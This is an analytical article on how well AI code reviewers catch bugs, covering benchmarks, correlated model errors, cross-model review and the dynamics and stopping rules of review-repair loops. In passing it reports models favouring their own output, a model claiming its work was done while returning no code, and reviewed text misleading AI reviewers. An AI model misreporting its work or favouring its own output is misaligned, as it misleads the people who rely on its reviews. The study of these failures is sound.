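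*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on 174 bugs that users reported later, rather than on human review comments. It traces each bug to the pull request that introduced it and uses language models to judge whether any of a reviewer's comments identified the bug. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs.

The highest scores on ordinary bugs come from newer models that could explore the whole repository. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from 1,000 PRs in 98 open-source repositories. In half of the PRs, a human reviewer spotted the bug before the merge, and in the other half somebody reported it afterwards. The AI reviewer isn't told that there is a bug, and it ranks its findings by severity. It gets credit if at least two of three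 judging models match one of its top five findings to the known bug.

Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people spotted before the merge and 64.2% of those they found only later, or 71.9% overall. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%. At that pace such figures soon go out of date, and stronger models have come out since. For a team that wants to drop human review of some files, the 64.2% is probably more relevant, because those bugs had already got past people and tests.

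Yang, He and colleagues tested four of the models on another 800 PRs from two large private repositories, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. A company with a large private codebase should therefore not expect the models to match their public scores on its code.

Security flaws require a more exact diagnosis. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) presents SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 historical changes that introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. A finding counts as a catch only if a judging model decides that it explains the root cause. Eight recent models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. A benchmark that gave credit for naming the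 right file would have counted these as catches. A developer who followed such a report might add a needless check and leave the vulnerability in place.

These benchmarks also leave out faults that nobody has discovered. They measure false alarms poorly, because a comment that matches no known fault may still describe a real one.

### A third of the bugs and one percent of the findings

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a retrospective analysis of past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. If the automated Claude reviewer had read every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached production and missed the rest.

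That miss rate probably doesn't apply to bugs in general, because the analysis covers only bugs that had already got past Anthropic's engineers and tests, not the easier ones they had stopped. Catching a third of the remaining bugs is a real gain. But Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents there were or how it decided what counted as a catch, and a finding prevents an incident only if somebody acts on it.

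Three months earlier, when it launched Code Review, Anthropic had reported that engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. A reviewer can have that low an error rate and still catch only one third of the bugs that cause incidents, because the rate is a share of the findings it posts, and a missed bug produces no finding. Suppose that a year's changes contain 90 bugs that would cause incidents. The reviewer posts 3,000 findings, 30 of which each identify a different one of those bugs, and engineers mark 25 findings as incorrect. Less than 1% of the findings are marked incorrect, but the reviewer has missed 60 of the 90 bugs.

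Pereira and colleagues found a similar combination in Google's Gemini Code Assist. The judging models rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, so a customer who read only the comments would think well of it, but it detected just 8.1% of the known defects.

The 1% figure also probably understates false alarms, because an engineer who ignores a mistaken finding, or makes a harmless but needless change to satisfy it, may never mark it as incorrect. The figure cannot be used as $f$ in the formulas above, because it counts findings, including minor ones, while $f$ is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags.

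A tool's maker can trade one kind of error for the other. For example, having the reviewer post only high-confidence findings reduces false alarms but increases misses. Yang, He and colleagues did the opposite by replacing a prompt that favoured important findings with one that asked for a comprehensive list. Claude Opus 4.8 then caught 75.5% of the bugs people had found before the merge, up from 70.0%, and 52.6% of those found later, up from 46.6%. The number of findings per review rose from about three to between four and five. Claude Opus 5 already posted about six per review under the old prompt, and the new prompt hardly changed how many bugs it caught in its top five findings.

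### Faults that a reader of the diff cannot see

Some misses happen because the diff doesn't contain the evidence, and they have little to do with how cautious the reviewer is. The diff shows what the writer did, but not which requirements the writer left out. In the online shop, a payment key built from the customer's number and the amount looks correct to anyone who doesn't know that customers sometimes buy the same voucher twice. The AI reviewer has to get that fact from the PR description, an instruction file or a person.

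AI reviewers also miss problems that depend on a project's unwritten conventions. On c-CRAB, the tools did poorly on concerns about design and documentation, and they caught only 7.9% to 27.0% of the human reviewers' concerns about maintainability. Zhang and colleagues describe a reviewer who asked for a particular way of detecting the Colab programming environment because the rest of the project did it that way. The submitted code wasn't wrong in itself, and only someone familiar with the project would have objected. Text inside the reviewed code can also mislead an AI reviewer.

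Other faults depend on code that the change doesn't touch. One SecPRBench case comes from Wasmtime, a program that runs untrusted code in a sandbox. The change made a function expect a different numbering for its tables, but a caller outside the diff still used the old numbering, so the program could access the wrong table. To catch this, a reviewer has to find the function's callers and work out what each one passes to it.

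In CRBugBench, agents scored lower on private code than on public code, partly because fewer of the private bugs could be identified from the diff alone. The odds that an agent caught a bug were 2.6 times as high when the diff alone revealed it, after adjustment for the size of the change and other factors. Such bugs made up 46.1% of the public tasks and only 22.8% of the private ones, which accounts for about a fifth of the gap in performance.

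Access to the whole repository is of limited help, because models usually open the right file but often fail to identify the bug in it. In CRBugBench, the six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported a problem in that file in 80.2%, and identified the actual bug in 56.2%. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in 75% of its runs.

AI review is also more likely to miss faults in larger changes, even when all the evidence is in the diff. Yang, He and colleagues found that the odds of catching a fault fell by about 41% for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. This is worrying for companies such as Meta, where changes have grown much longer. The odds of catching a fault in a bug fix were also about half those for a new feature. The researchers suspect that an agent concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what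 else it breaks. The shop's voucher bug, for example, was a side effect of the payment fix.

Load problems depend on how much data and traffic the program will handle. Suppose the shop adds a page that fetches a list of orders and sends the database a separate query for each one. The page loads at once in a test with ten orders, but with 50,000 it may bring the database to a halt. Programmers call this an N+1 query, and *Bigger Isn't Always Better* found that its five models almost never detected it. The diff contains the loop but doesn't show how many orders there will be. A reviewer could try the page with a large list, but the agents in CRBugBench used only 8% of their steps to run code and about 75% to read and search it.

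## Whether a second reviewer sees what the first missed

Claude Opus 5 missed 28% of the bugs in CRBugBench. Reviewing each change again helps only if the second review catches bugs that the first one missed.

Suppose each review misses 30% of faults. If the misses are independent, two reviews together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and five miss only 0.24%. But some faults may be undetectable for a particular model, however many times it reads the code. The share of faults that remain after $N$ reviews is then

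$$c + (1-c)m^N$$

Here $c$ is the share of faults that the model can never detect, and $m$ is the chance that one review misses a detectable fault. If the reviews' misses are independent, the chance that all $N$ reviews miss a detectable fault is $m^N$.

With $c$ at 20% and $m$ at 12.5%, a single review misses 30% of faults, as before (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). More reviews soon stop helping:

| Reviews | Faults missed if all misses are independent | Faults missed if 20% are undetectable |
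|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% |

A benchmark that runs each reviewer once can't tell these two cases apart, because they differ only from the second review on.

Once a model has checked code, the faults it cannot detect also make up a larger share of those that remain. In the example, one review reduces 100 faults to 30, of which 20 are undetectable. If a coding agent rereads its work before opening a PR, a reviewer that uses the same model starts with those 30 faults and can never find two thirds of them.

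Real faults don't divide so neatly into detectable and undetectable. More generally, each fault has its own probability $q$ of escaping a review. For two reviews by one model, the average chance that both miss a fault is

$$E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \text{Var}(q)$$

The variance is what the simple multiplication leaves out. It is large when some faults are easy for the model and others nearly impossible. For two different models, A and B, the covariance takes its place:

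$$E[q_A q_B] = E[q_A]\,E[q_B] + \text{Cov}(q_A, q_B)$$

If both models struggle with the same faults, the covariance is high and the second model adds little. If they struggle with different faults, even a weaker second model can add more than a second review by the first. For example, if Claude and Codex each consistently miss 20% of faults, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%. It would be 4% if their misses were unrelated.

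More reviews also mean more false alarms. Five independent reviews that each flag 5% of sound changes would together flag 23% of them.

### Errors that coincide

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides each output. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Without communicating, the students each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

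Every version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of the students. Twenty-three models, running in five harnesses, each tried to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 programs never failed on the million random inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

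Changing the tool or the language often made no difference. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent tools, both programs sometimes failed, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs made the mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that encloses the points. A reviewer with the same misconception would probably approve the code.

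Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 to 131, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs. Voting can remove a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that most of the voters share.

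Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit survives. They had twelve models solve 224 contest-style problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Their measure is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{actual gain from voting}}{\text{gain expected if failures were independent}}$$

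Groups of three programs from one model scored 0.27, and groups from at least two models scored 0.44. Groups of five did no better, scoring 0.24 for one model and 0.44 for mixed models. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.59 in groups of three, so which models are paired matters a lot. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which its programs had passed a basic screening, and the best pair solved 97%.

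Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. This weakens the case for adding a second reviewer mainly to catch unusual cases. Still, code review is less demanding than majority voting, because a vote requires two of three programs to be right, while a single reviewer can report a bug, provided that nobody discards the finding.

Language models also make correlated errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that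 picks the two best models available may therefore get less variety in errors than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge the answers of others. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Similarly, a reviewing model can approve faulty code if it makes the same wrong assumption as the model that wrote it, such as about how a payment provider handles repeated requests.

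*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people, but that range comes from other work, so the comparison is rough. Although forecasting is very different from reading code, this is another case in which three companies' models provided much less than three independent opinions.

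### Claude and Codex on each other's drafts

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested review directly, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions with hidden tests. The problems appeared after the models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised the solutions.

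Each of the two models worked alone, reviewed its own drafts, and reviewed the other model's drafts, which made six conditions. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. A repair is a failing draft that passed after review, and a breakage is the reverse.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Repairs | Breakages |
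|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude and Codex both improved Codex's drafts when they reviewed them. Of the 33 drafts that failed, Claude repaired 26 and Codex repaired 21, so Codex could find errors on review that it had missed while drafting. Most of the benefit came from reviewing the drafts at all, whichever model did it. After subtracting the programs that review broke, Claude's review left six more working programs than Codex's self-review, a difference that could be due to chance.

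Claude's drafts left much less room for improvement because only ten failed. Each reviewer repaired three of them, so on these few cases a different model was no better than Claude at correcting Claude's errors. But Codex broke 13 of Claude's 106 working drafts, about 12%, while Claude broke three. When so few drafts fail, even a careful reviewer has far more chances to break a working draft than to repair a failed one.

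In one case, Claude had solved a problem about the median of a moving window by keeping the values in a sorted list. Codex replaced the list with another data structure, a heap, and the new program failed. After reading a sample of cases, Xiang and colleagues had the impression that Codex tended to start over when uncertain, whereas Claude kept the draft's structure and changed one part. They didn't measure how often this happened.

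The experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a stronger one. Claude was the better programmer on these tasks, so its success with Codex's drafts may have come entirely from greater skill rather than different blind spots. Claude working alone solved 106 problems at about $0.23 each, while Codex with Claude as reviewer solved 104 at about $0.44. A team with access to both would have done slightly better, at about half the price, by having Claude write the program without review. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar result with voting, where the best single model beat every combination.

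The table may overstate how many programming errors were corrected. At least one of Claude's repairs only removed formatting marks that had prevented the evaluator from reading the program, and Xiang and colleagues didn't classify all the repairs. The improvements to Codex's drafts were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the harm Codex did to Claude's drafts was narrowly significant. But a direct comparison of the two mixed pairings found no significant difference, so the results don't establish that Codex writing and Claude reviewing is better than the reverse.

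Requiring the reviewer to always return a program probably also increased the breakages. Similarly, Jin and Chen got models to reject more correct code by asking for a fix along with the verdict. In a normal review, the writer can reject the reviewer's findings. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether the draft needs any changes before making them. Both models now have successors, and results on single-file contest problems are weak evidence about faults that depend on the rest of a repository.

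### One model in several roles

Every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, and paddo objects, "If Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it." In his own process, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews the code after Claude has, and Claude then checks each finding.

In his logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026, paddo found 51 reviews in which a second model checked changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model reported at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it reported a serious one. Codex and Grok separately found a bug that counted a refund twice after a request to the payment company Stripe timed out. Another bug let one user read someone else's files.

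The 51 reviews cover far fewer changes. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious finding were of one large PR. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, which may have made it miss more. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were introduced after the first review. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them. He calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark". Claude judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong.

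The logs also don't compare Codex with a second Claude review. Another Claude review would have found some of these bugs too, unless Claude would miss all of them every time. To show that switching models helped, paddo would have to give some changes a second Claude review and others a Codex review, then compare the new bugs each found.

His benchmark results are more relevant to shared blind spots. He had models redo past changes to a production codebase and graded the results with the tests from the original fixes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four runs, even at its maximum effort, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. On another change, no model from any company passed. These results come from writing changes, not reviewing them, and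 four runs are too few to prove that a model cannot detect a fault. A model that got something right half the time would still fail all four about 6% of the time.

Conor Bronsdon, who hosts a podcast on AI, also has a model from a different family review his agents' code, to reduce shared blind spots. He concedes in *My Robot Army* (2026) that models from different families can still make the same mistake.

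The argument for using one model in several roles is that seeing the writer's conversation can cause a reviewer to miss errors. If the online shop's agent reviews its payment fix in the same session, its reasons for keeping the key in memory are still part of its input. A new session contains only what the harness passes on. Anthropic's training material gives this as the reason for using a separate verifier, whose verdict "is not colored by the assumptions that produced the code". This explanation is reasonable but needs evidence.

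*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 short programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in four ways: once in the session that had produced the work, twice in that session, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the finished work. The scores are F1, averaged over repeated runs.

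| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

A review in a new session, given only the finished work, was clearly better than a second review in the old session, which supports moving second reviews to a new session. But it wasn't significantly better than a single review by the writer in the old session, and it found slightly fewer of the planted errors (27.1% compared with 28.3%).

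The first version of Song's paper claimed more, but Song later excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so he could not confirm that they came from the model. Without that run, two of the claimed advantages were no longer significant. Language may also have affected the comparison, because Claude wrote its reviews in Korean in the old sessions and in English in the new ones. The errors were planted, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a new session frees a reviewer from the reasoning behind the writer's own mistakes.

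Song cites a more direct test by Ken Tsui, who gave 14 open-source models the same errors both as part of their own answers and as text from someone else. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct when the text came from someone else. The models did not use step-by-step reasoning, so the figure may be much lower for current coding agents. The test suggests that some apparent blind spots come from how the harness presents the work, and would disappear if the same model received it as a reviewer.

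The self-reviews in Xiang and colleagues' experiment also fit this explanation. The reviewer had a separate prompt and no memory of writing the draft, and Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failures. But the experiment did not include review within the original session for comparison, so the new context may not have caused the repairs. Under the same setup, Claude's self-review produced no overall gain.

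A fresh context doesn't change what the model learned in training, so if Claude never learned how a payment provider treats repeated keys, a new Claude session will have the same gap unless it looks up the answer or runs a test. Telling each agent to look for a different class of bug, as Anthropic's Code Review does, may lead it to examine code that a general review would pass over. There is little evidence on how much this reduces correlated errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that varying the prompt raised the effectiveness of voting only from 0.41 to 0.44 in groups of three, but their prompts varied the approach to writing a program, not the kind of bug to look for.

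A model's preference for its own work is a separate problem from a shared blind spot. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This result may not carry over to code review, because Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

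If reviewers prefer code from their own model, they would be too lenient with it and too ready to rewrite everyone else's. Codex broke 7% of its own working drafts and 12% of Claude's, which is consistent with such a preference, but the numbers are small and the drafts were different. Hiding the author's name may not remove the preference if the model favours solutions like the ones it would write.

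A company can measure on its own code how much a second model adds. Anthropic turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score improves. A company with such a test set could run its reviewer several times on each incident to find the ones it never catches, then try other models on those. It could also run all the models on sound changes to count the extra false alarms. In his post, paddo admits that he has never scored his reviewers and doesn't know whether Grok "earns its place next to Codex".

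## What happens when review and repair are repeated

Each round of a review loop repairs some faulty programs and breaks some working ones, so more rounds can raise or lower quality.

### The level at which a loop settles

Suppose a share $q_t$ of a team's programs is right after round $t$. Let $f$ be the chance that a round fixes a wrong program (a fix rate, unrelated to the false-alarm rate), and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. After the next round, the right programs are those that were right and survived, plus those that the round fixed:

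$$q_{t+1} = q_t(1-b) + (1-q_t)f$$

The share stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, so that $(1-q)f = qb$. Solving for $q$ gives the level at which the loop settles:

$$q^* = \frac{f}{f+b}$$

Subtracting $q^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows how fast the loop approaches that level:

$$q_{t+1} - q^* = (1-f-b)(q_t - q^*)$$

If $f + b$ is below 1, each round closes the same fraction of the gap between the current share of correct code and the level where the loop settles, whether the loop starts above or below that level. With $f$ at 50% and $b$ at 5%, the loop settles at 91% correct, so the same reviewer would improve code that is 80% right and damage code that is 97% right. A reviewer that makes fewer changes, with rates of 10% and 1%, would approach the same level more slowly.

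The Claude and Codex experiment gives counts for both rates. When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 of 33 faulty programs and broke 6 of 83 working ones, so $f$ is 64%, $b$ is 7%, and the loop would settle near 90% working programs. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 of 10 faulty programs and broke 13 of 106 working ones. At those rates, 30% and 12%, the loop would settle near 71%, far below the 91.4% that Claude achieved with no review.

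| Writer | Reviewer | Before review | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 74.9% | 71.0% |

Xiang and colleagues ran only one round, so everything after that column is a projection that assumes constant rates. Some of the counts are also tiny. Three repairs out of ten are compatible with a true repair rate from 7% to 65%, which would put the last row's final level between 35% and 84% if the breakage rate is right. Even the top of that range is below Claude's starting point. When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it repaired three programs and broke three, so the projected pass rate stays the same while individual programs keep changing between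 right and wrong.

The formula also explains why review gets harder to justify as coding agents improve. If 99% of a team's programs are correct and the reviewer repairs 60% of the faulty ones, another round improves quality only if the reviewer breaks fewer than about 0.6% of the working ones.

### Rates that change from round to round

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, derived the same threshold and then measured what happens over several rounds. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 30 faulty Python functions and made it revise each one three times, even if the function already worked. Before each revision, the model received one of six kinds of evidence: a current trace (the latest version's test results and up to three failures), a bare pass or fail for the latest version, a trace from the previous version, a bare pass or fail from the previous version,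 a deliberately reversed result, or no evidence. They ran each combination of function and evidence five times, producing 900 sequences of revisions. They counted a program as right only if it also passed two sets of tests that the model never saw.

With current traces, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second, and 69.3% after the third. The share that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3%, so 16% of the sequences produced a correct program but ended with an incorrect one.

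These percentages are enough to work out the two rates. Each kind of evidence had 150 sequences, all starting from faulty code, so the first revision repaired 123 of 150. The second repaired 4 of the remaining 27 and broke 26 of the 123. The repair rate fell from 82% to 15% in a single round. This is a serious problem for any projection that holds the rate constant, including the table above.

We should expect this kind of fall, because the easy faults get fixed first. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), models had five attempts to repair faulty programs and saw test results each time, and most of the successes came in the first two attempts. The paper attributes this to the models' own reasoning and rejects the explanation that the remaining problems were harder. A flattening curve can't show which explanation is right, because harder remaining problems would also flatten it.

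Repetition did not always cause breakage either. When the model in Gao and colleagues' experiment was told only whether the current version passed or failed, 70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0% of its programs were correct over the three rounds. They conclude that neither "more rounds help" nor "more rounds hurt" is true in general.

The breakage rate also varies between models. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents repaired programs that had stopped working after a change. Codex's repairs seldom harmed the programs' original behaviour, but open models' repairs often did. Training may also lower the rate. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes a repair model that is rewarded only if its new program passes the test the old one failed and still passes every test the old one passed. This discourages breakages that the tests can detect.

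A loop with no limit can also repeatedly break and repair the same program. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models search for bugs in contest programs and fix them for up to 100 rounds. The models saw the current program but no tests or record of earlier rounds. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and fixed one bug at a time with randomness turned off, it broke 29.3% of the correct programs per round and repaired 6.2% of the broken ones.

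Many of these sequences ended in a cycle in which the model added a change, removed it and added it again. In some cycles the program alternated between correct and incorrect, so the final code worked or failed depending on whether the loop stopped after an odd or even number of rounds. Cycles were rarer when the model rewrote the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suspect that a model has often learned one correct way to write a program and treats other correct versions as faulty. Rewriting the whole file would let it switch to the version it has learned, while a series of small edits would leave a mixture of versions.

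They also found a pattern in the internal activity of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that tracks whether it judges code to be buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it broke no correct programs and repaired no faulty ones. This is an extreme case, but in general, making a model more reluctant to edit lowers $b$ and can also lower $f$, and the final level depends on the ratio between them. Both models are weak by current standards, and a reviewer that can run tests would do better than these percentages suggest.

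Giving the reviewer the full history should prevent some cycles, but it introduces other errors. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,269 review tasks from pull requests that people had discussed and revised over several rounds. The reviewing model receives the current diff and the discussion so far, and must report each defect as new, still open, resolved or reopened. Models performed worse as the rounds accumulated, losing track of open defects and confusing old, resolved and new ones. In an automatic loop, losing track of an open defect can end the process too early, and reporting a resolved one again can trigger a needless revision.

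### Evidence about an older version

In a free-running loop, it is hard to tell whether bad evidence causes breakages, because different evidence soon leads to different programs. Gao and colleagues therefore chose one wrong and one correct version of each of 27 functions from their study. They gave the model these same programs with different kinds of evidence and allowed it to return the code unchanged. They then repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how many times each model broke a correct program, out of 135 attempts.

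| Evidence supplied with a correct program | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail | 0 | 4 |
| Current trace | 5 | 4 |
| No evidence | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of similar length | 2 | 17 |
| Trace from the earlier, faulty version | 12 | 34 |

The larger model broke 25% of the correct programs when it received an outdated failure report, and 3% when it received a current one. That difference was statistically significant, but no differences were significant for the smaller model. The larger model also broke 17 programs when it received neutral text, so part of the damage probably came from giving it any long passage to respond to.

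One function encrypts text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The faulty version shifted letters by 12 places, and the repaired version by the correct 4. When the 7B model received the repaired version with the old failure report, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. The report was accurate about the inputs and expected outputs, but it described the faulty version, which had already been replaced.

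The online shop could have the same problem. A review that takes 20 minutes may finish after the writer has pushed another commit. If its comments concern a payment key that the writer has since replaced, an agent that acts on them without checking may restore the old key.

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to attach a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code, to each piece of evidence. The harness does not start a revision if the fingerprint doesn't match the current version. This rule would have blocked all 46 breakages in the recorded runs that followed an outdated trace. That result follows from the rule itself, since every outdated trace has the wrong fingerprint.

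The more informative test was a live comparison of 540 runs. The guarded loop checked the fingerprint, accepted a patch only if it passed a separate set of tests, and kept the last good version. Without these guards, the model broke 13 of 135 correct programs and repaired 100 of 135 faulty ones. With them, it broke none but repaired only 93. The number of runs that ended with an accepted and correct program fell from 219 to 211 out of 270, and the guarded loop missed the target that the researchers had set in advance. All 13 breakages came from three of the 27 functions, so the result does not statistically establish that the guards protect correct programs. The researchers also tested the guards only together, so the fingerprint's contribution is unknown.

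The researchers tried a similar bundle on 24 historical bugs in real Python projects, but their agents completed too few repairs to provide much evidence about the guards. In another 576 runs, the researchers varied the revision limit from one to eight and found no clear effect, but the agents rarely reached the limit.

Some breakages need a much simpler remedy. In all five of the 7B model's breakages that followed a current trace, the model replied that the work was done but included no code, and the harness treated the reply as a broken program. Gao and colleagues propose having the model explicitly choose whether to keep the code, patch it, or pass the problem to someone else. A reply without a valid patch then leaves the working version unchanged.

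### Fifty rounds overnight

The Claude Code team introduced its three-round limit after a loop of this kind ran for more than fifty rounds overnight on one pull request. A human developer can decide that a comment about a variable name doesn't matter and merge anyway. An agent told to resolve review comments will usually edit the code, since another edit takes little effort and an open comment looks like unfinished work. The new commit starts another review, and the reviewer, whose job is to report problems, often has something else to report.

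Review and repair can continue for several rounds even with a good reviewer. Anthropic reported that reviews of large PRs produced findings 84% of the time. If every round had that chance of producing a finding, the first clean review would take about six rounds on average, whether or not the findings mattered.

The team found that about 59% of the findings from later rounds concerned problems already present in the first. InfoQ likewise describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on pre-existing code. So the later rounds mostly found problems the reviewer had missed at first, and a more thorough first review could have made many of those rounds unnecessary. The other 41% or so must have arrived with the revisions. That share is substantial, but not all of it need be breakages, because a revision can also add new code with its own faults.

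According to paddo, the reviewer asks the author to rethink a change that reaches the limit. The average number of rounds fell from 2.08 to 1.32. This saves time and money, but it isn't evidence of better code, because a cap lowers the average just by cutting off the longest loops. If one PR in a hundred ran for fifty rounds, stopping it at three would lower the average by almost half a round without changing anything for the other 99.

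The argument against a cap is that later rounds can still find real bugs. Paddo's own process has no limit, and one large PR "went round after round", with each round finding more bugs in refund handling. Many were genuine, and he thinks some may have come from the previous round's fixes. A limit of three rounds would have left real refund bugs in the code, unless somebody then took the advice to rethink.

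Other developers have had similar trouble. A talk announced by the developer community AI Tinkerers presents Loopbreaker, a tool whose developer built the original system after an AI review had run thirteen passes and was still producing objections to shipping. The tool fixes the list of behaviours a change must satisfy in advance and attaches the evidence to that list, so later passes can't add requirements. *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* (Schisler, 2026) describes a controlled run in which repeated AI review never settled, and recommends treating a failure to settle as a signal to stop.

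### When to stop

Of the common stopping rules, only a fixed cap on the number of rounds guarantees that the loop ends. The cap's effect on quality depends on which model writes and which reviews. In the projection above, when Codex reviews its own work, quality is within a point of its final level after three rounds, so a fourth would add little. When Codex reviews Claude's drafts, quality falls from the first round, so the best cap would be zero.

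A severity threshold keeps trivial findings from prolonging review. *Review Loop*, a published set of instructions for agents, separates findings the writer must fix from suggestions, and only the must-fix findings can prolong the loop. The writer fixes a suggestion if it takes little effort and concerns code the change already touches, and otherwise files it for later. Anthropic recommends reserving the label "important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or breach a policy, and reporting at most five nits per review. A team can also have the reviewer suppress new nits after the first round, so that style comments alone don't keep a one-line fix in review for seven rounds.

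Such a threshold relies on the reviewer's own severity ratings, which can be wrong. If the reviewer labels the shop's voucher bug a suggestion because the payment goes through, the loop will end with the bug still in the code. A stricter threshold ends more loops early and lets more mislabelled faults through.

Many loops stop when the reviewer finds no new serious problems in a round, but it may have missed some. Requiring two clean reviews in a row would help, but not with faults that the model can never detect.

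Gao and colleagues compared several stopping rules on their 900 recorded sequences. For each rule, they accepted the first revision that satisfied it and rejected the program if none of the three revisions did.

| The loop stops when | Programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that were wrong | Runs ending with an accepted, correct program | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer reports that it has finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 1.03 |
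| A larger model from the same family approves | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% | 1.52 |
| The writer reports that it has finished and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 1.55 |

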